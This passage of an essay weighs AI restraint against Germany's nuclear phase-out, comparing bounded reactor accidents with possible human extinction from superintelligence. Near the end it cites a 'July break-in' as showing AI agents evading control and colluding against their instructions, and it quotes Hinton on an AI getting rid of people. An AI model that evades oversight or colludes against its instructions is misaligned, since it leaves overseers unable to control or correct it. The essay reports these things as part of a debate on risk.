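Qian adds that the slowdown kept older, less safe reactors in use for longer. A halt to new AI models could likewise leave people relying on old ones with known faults. The parallel is only partial. A new reactor is usually safer than an old one of the same power, but a new AI model is usually also more capable, and advocates of restraint worry about that capability.

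### Whether an AI accident would be bounded

Advocates of restraint can accept the German figures and reply that the harm from a reactor accident is limited. A reactor holds a fixed amount of fuel, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb. In 1957, before the first large American nuclear power station opened, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people. With a limit like that, anyone can compare the deaths caution might prevent with the deaths it causes. If the German closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they would have had to prevent a disaster that killed 5,000 people every four and a half years to save as many lives as they took, and no country's reactors have been nearly that dangerous.

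Nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence. Hinton told Kennedy that if such a system saw people as an obstacle, it "could easily get rid of us". If that happened, nobody would be left to write better rules.

Sceptics answer that calling the possible loss unbounded assumes the point in dispute. LeCun and others who expect people to stay in control of AI also expect its accidents to resemble other engineering failures, with a limited number of victims. They are right that Hinton's scenario is not evidence that such a loss could happen, but their expectation that people will stay in control is also an assumption.

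The argument for restraint doesn't need the assumption if it relies on a probability. If slowing AI by a year led to a million deaths by delaying medical advances (an invented figure), and human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, then counting only those deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. A sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that a delay would reduce the risk that much, because otherwise any sufficiently terrible story could justify stopping any technology. The July break-in is modest evidence of the danger. It shows that agents can evade control and work together against their instructions, but not that they could do so on a scale that threatens everyone.

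Restraint can also be much narrower than Germany's. No country has started building a reactor of the Chernobyl type since 1986, but Russia and others have kept building safer designs, so they lost little by giving up that type. The deaths from coal smoke are a strong argument against stopping AI in general, but they are an argument against banning superintelligence only if less capable AI could not provide most of the same benefits.
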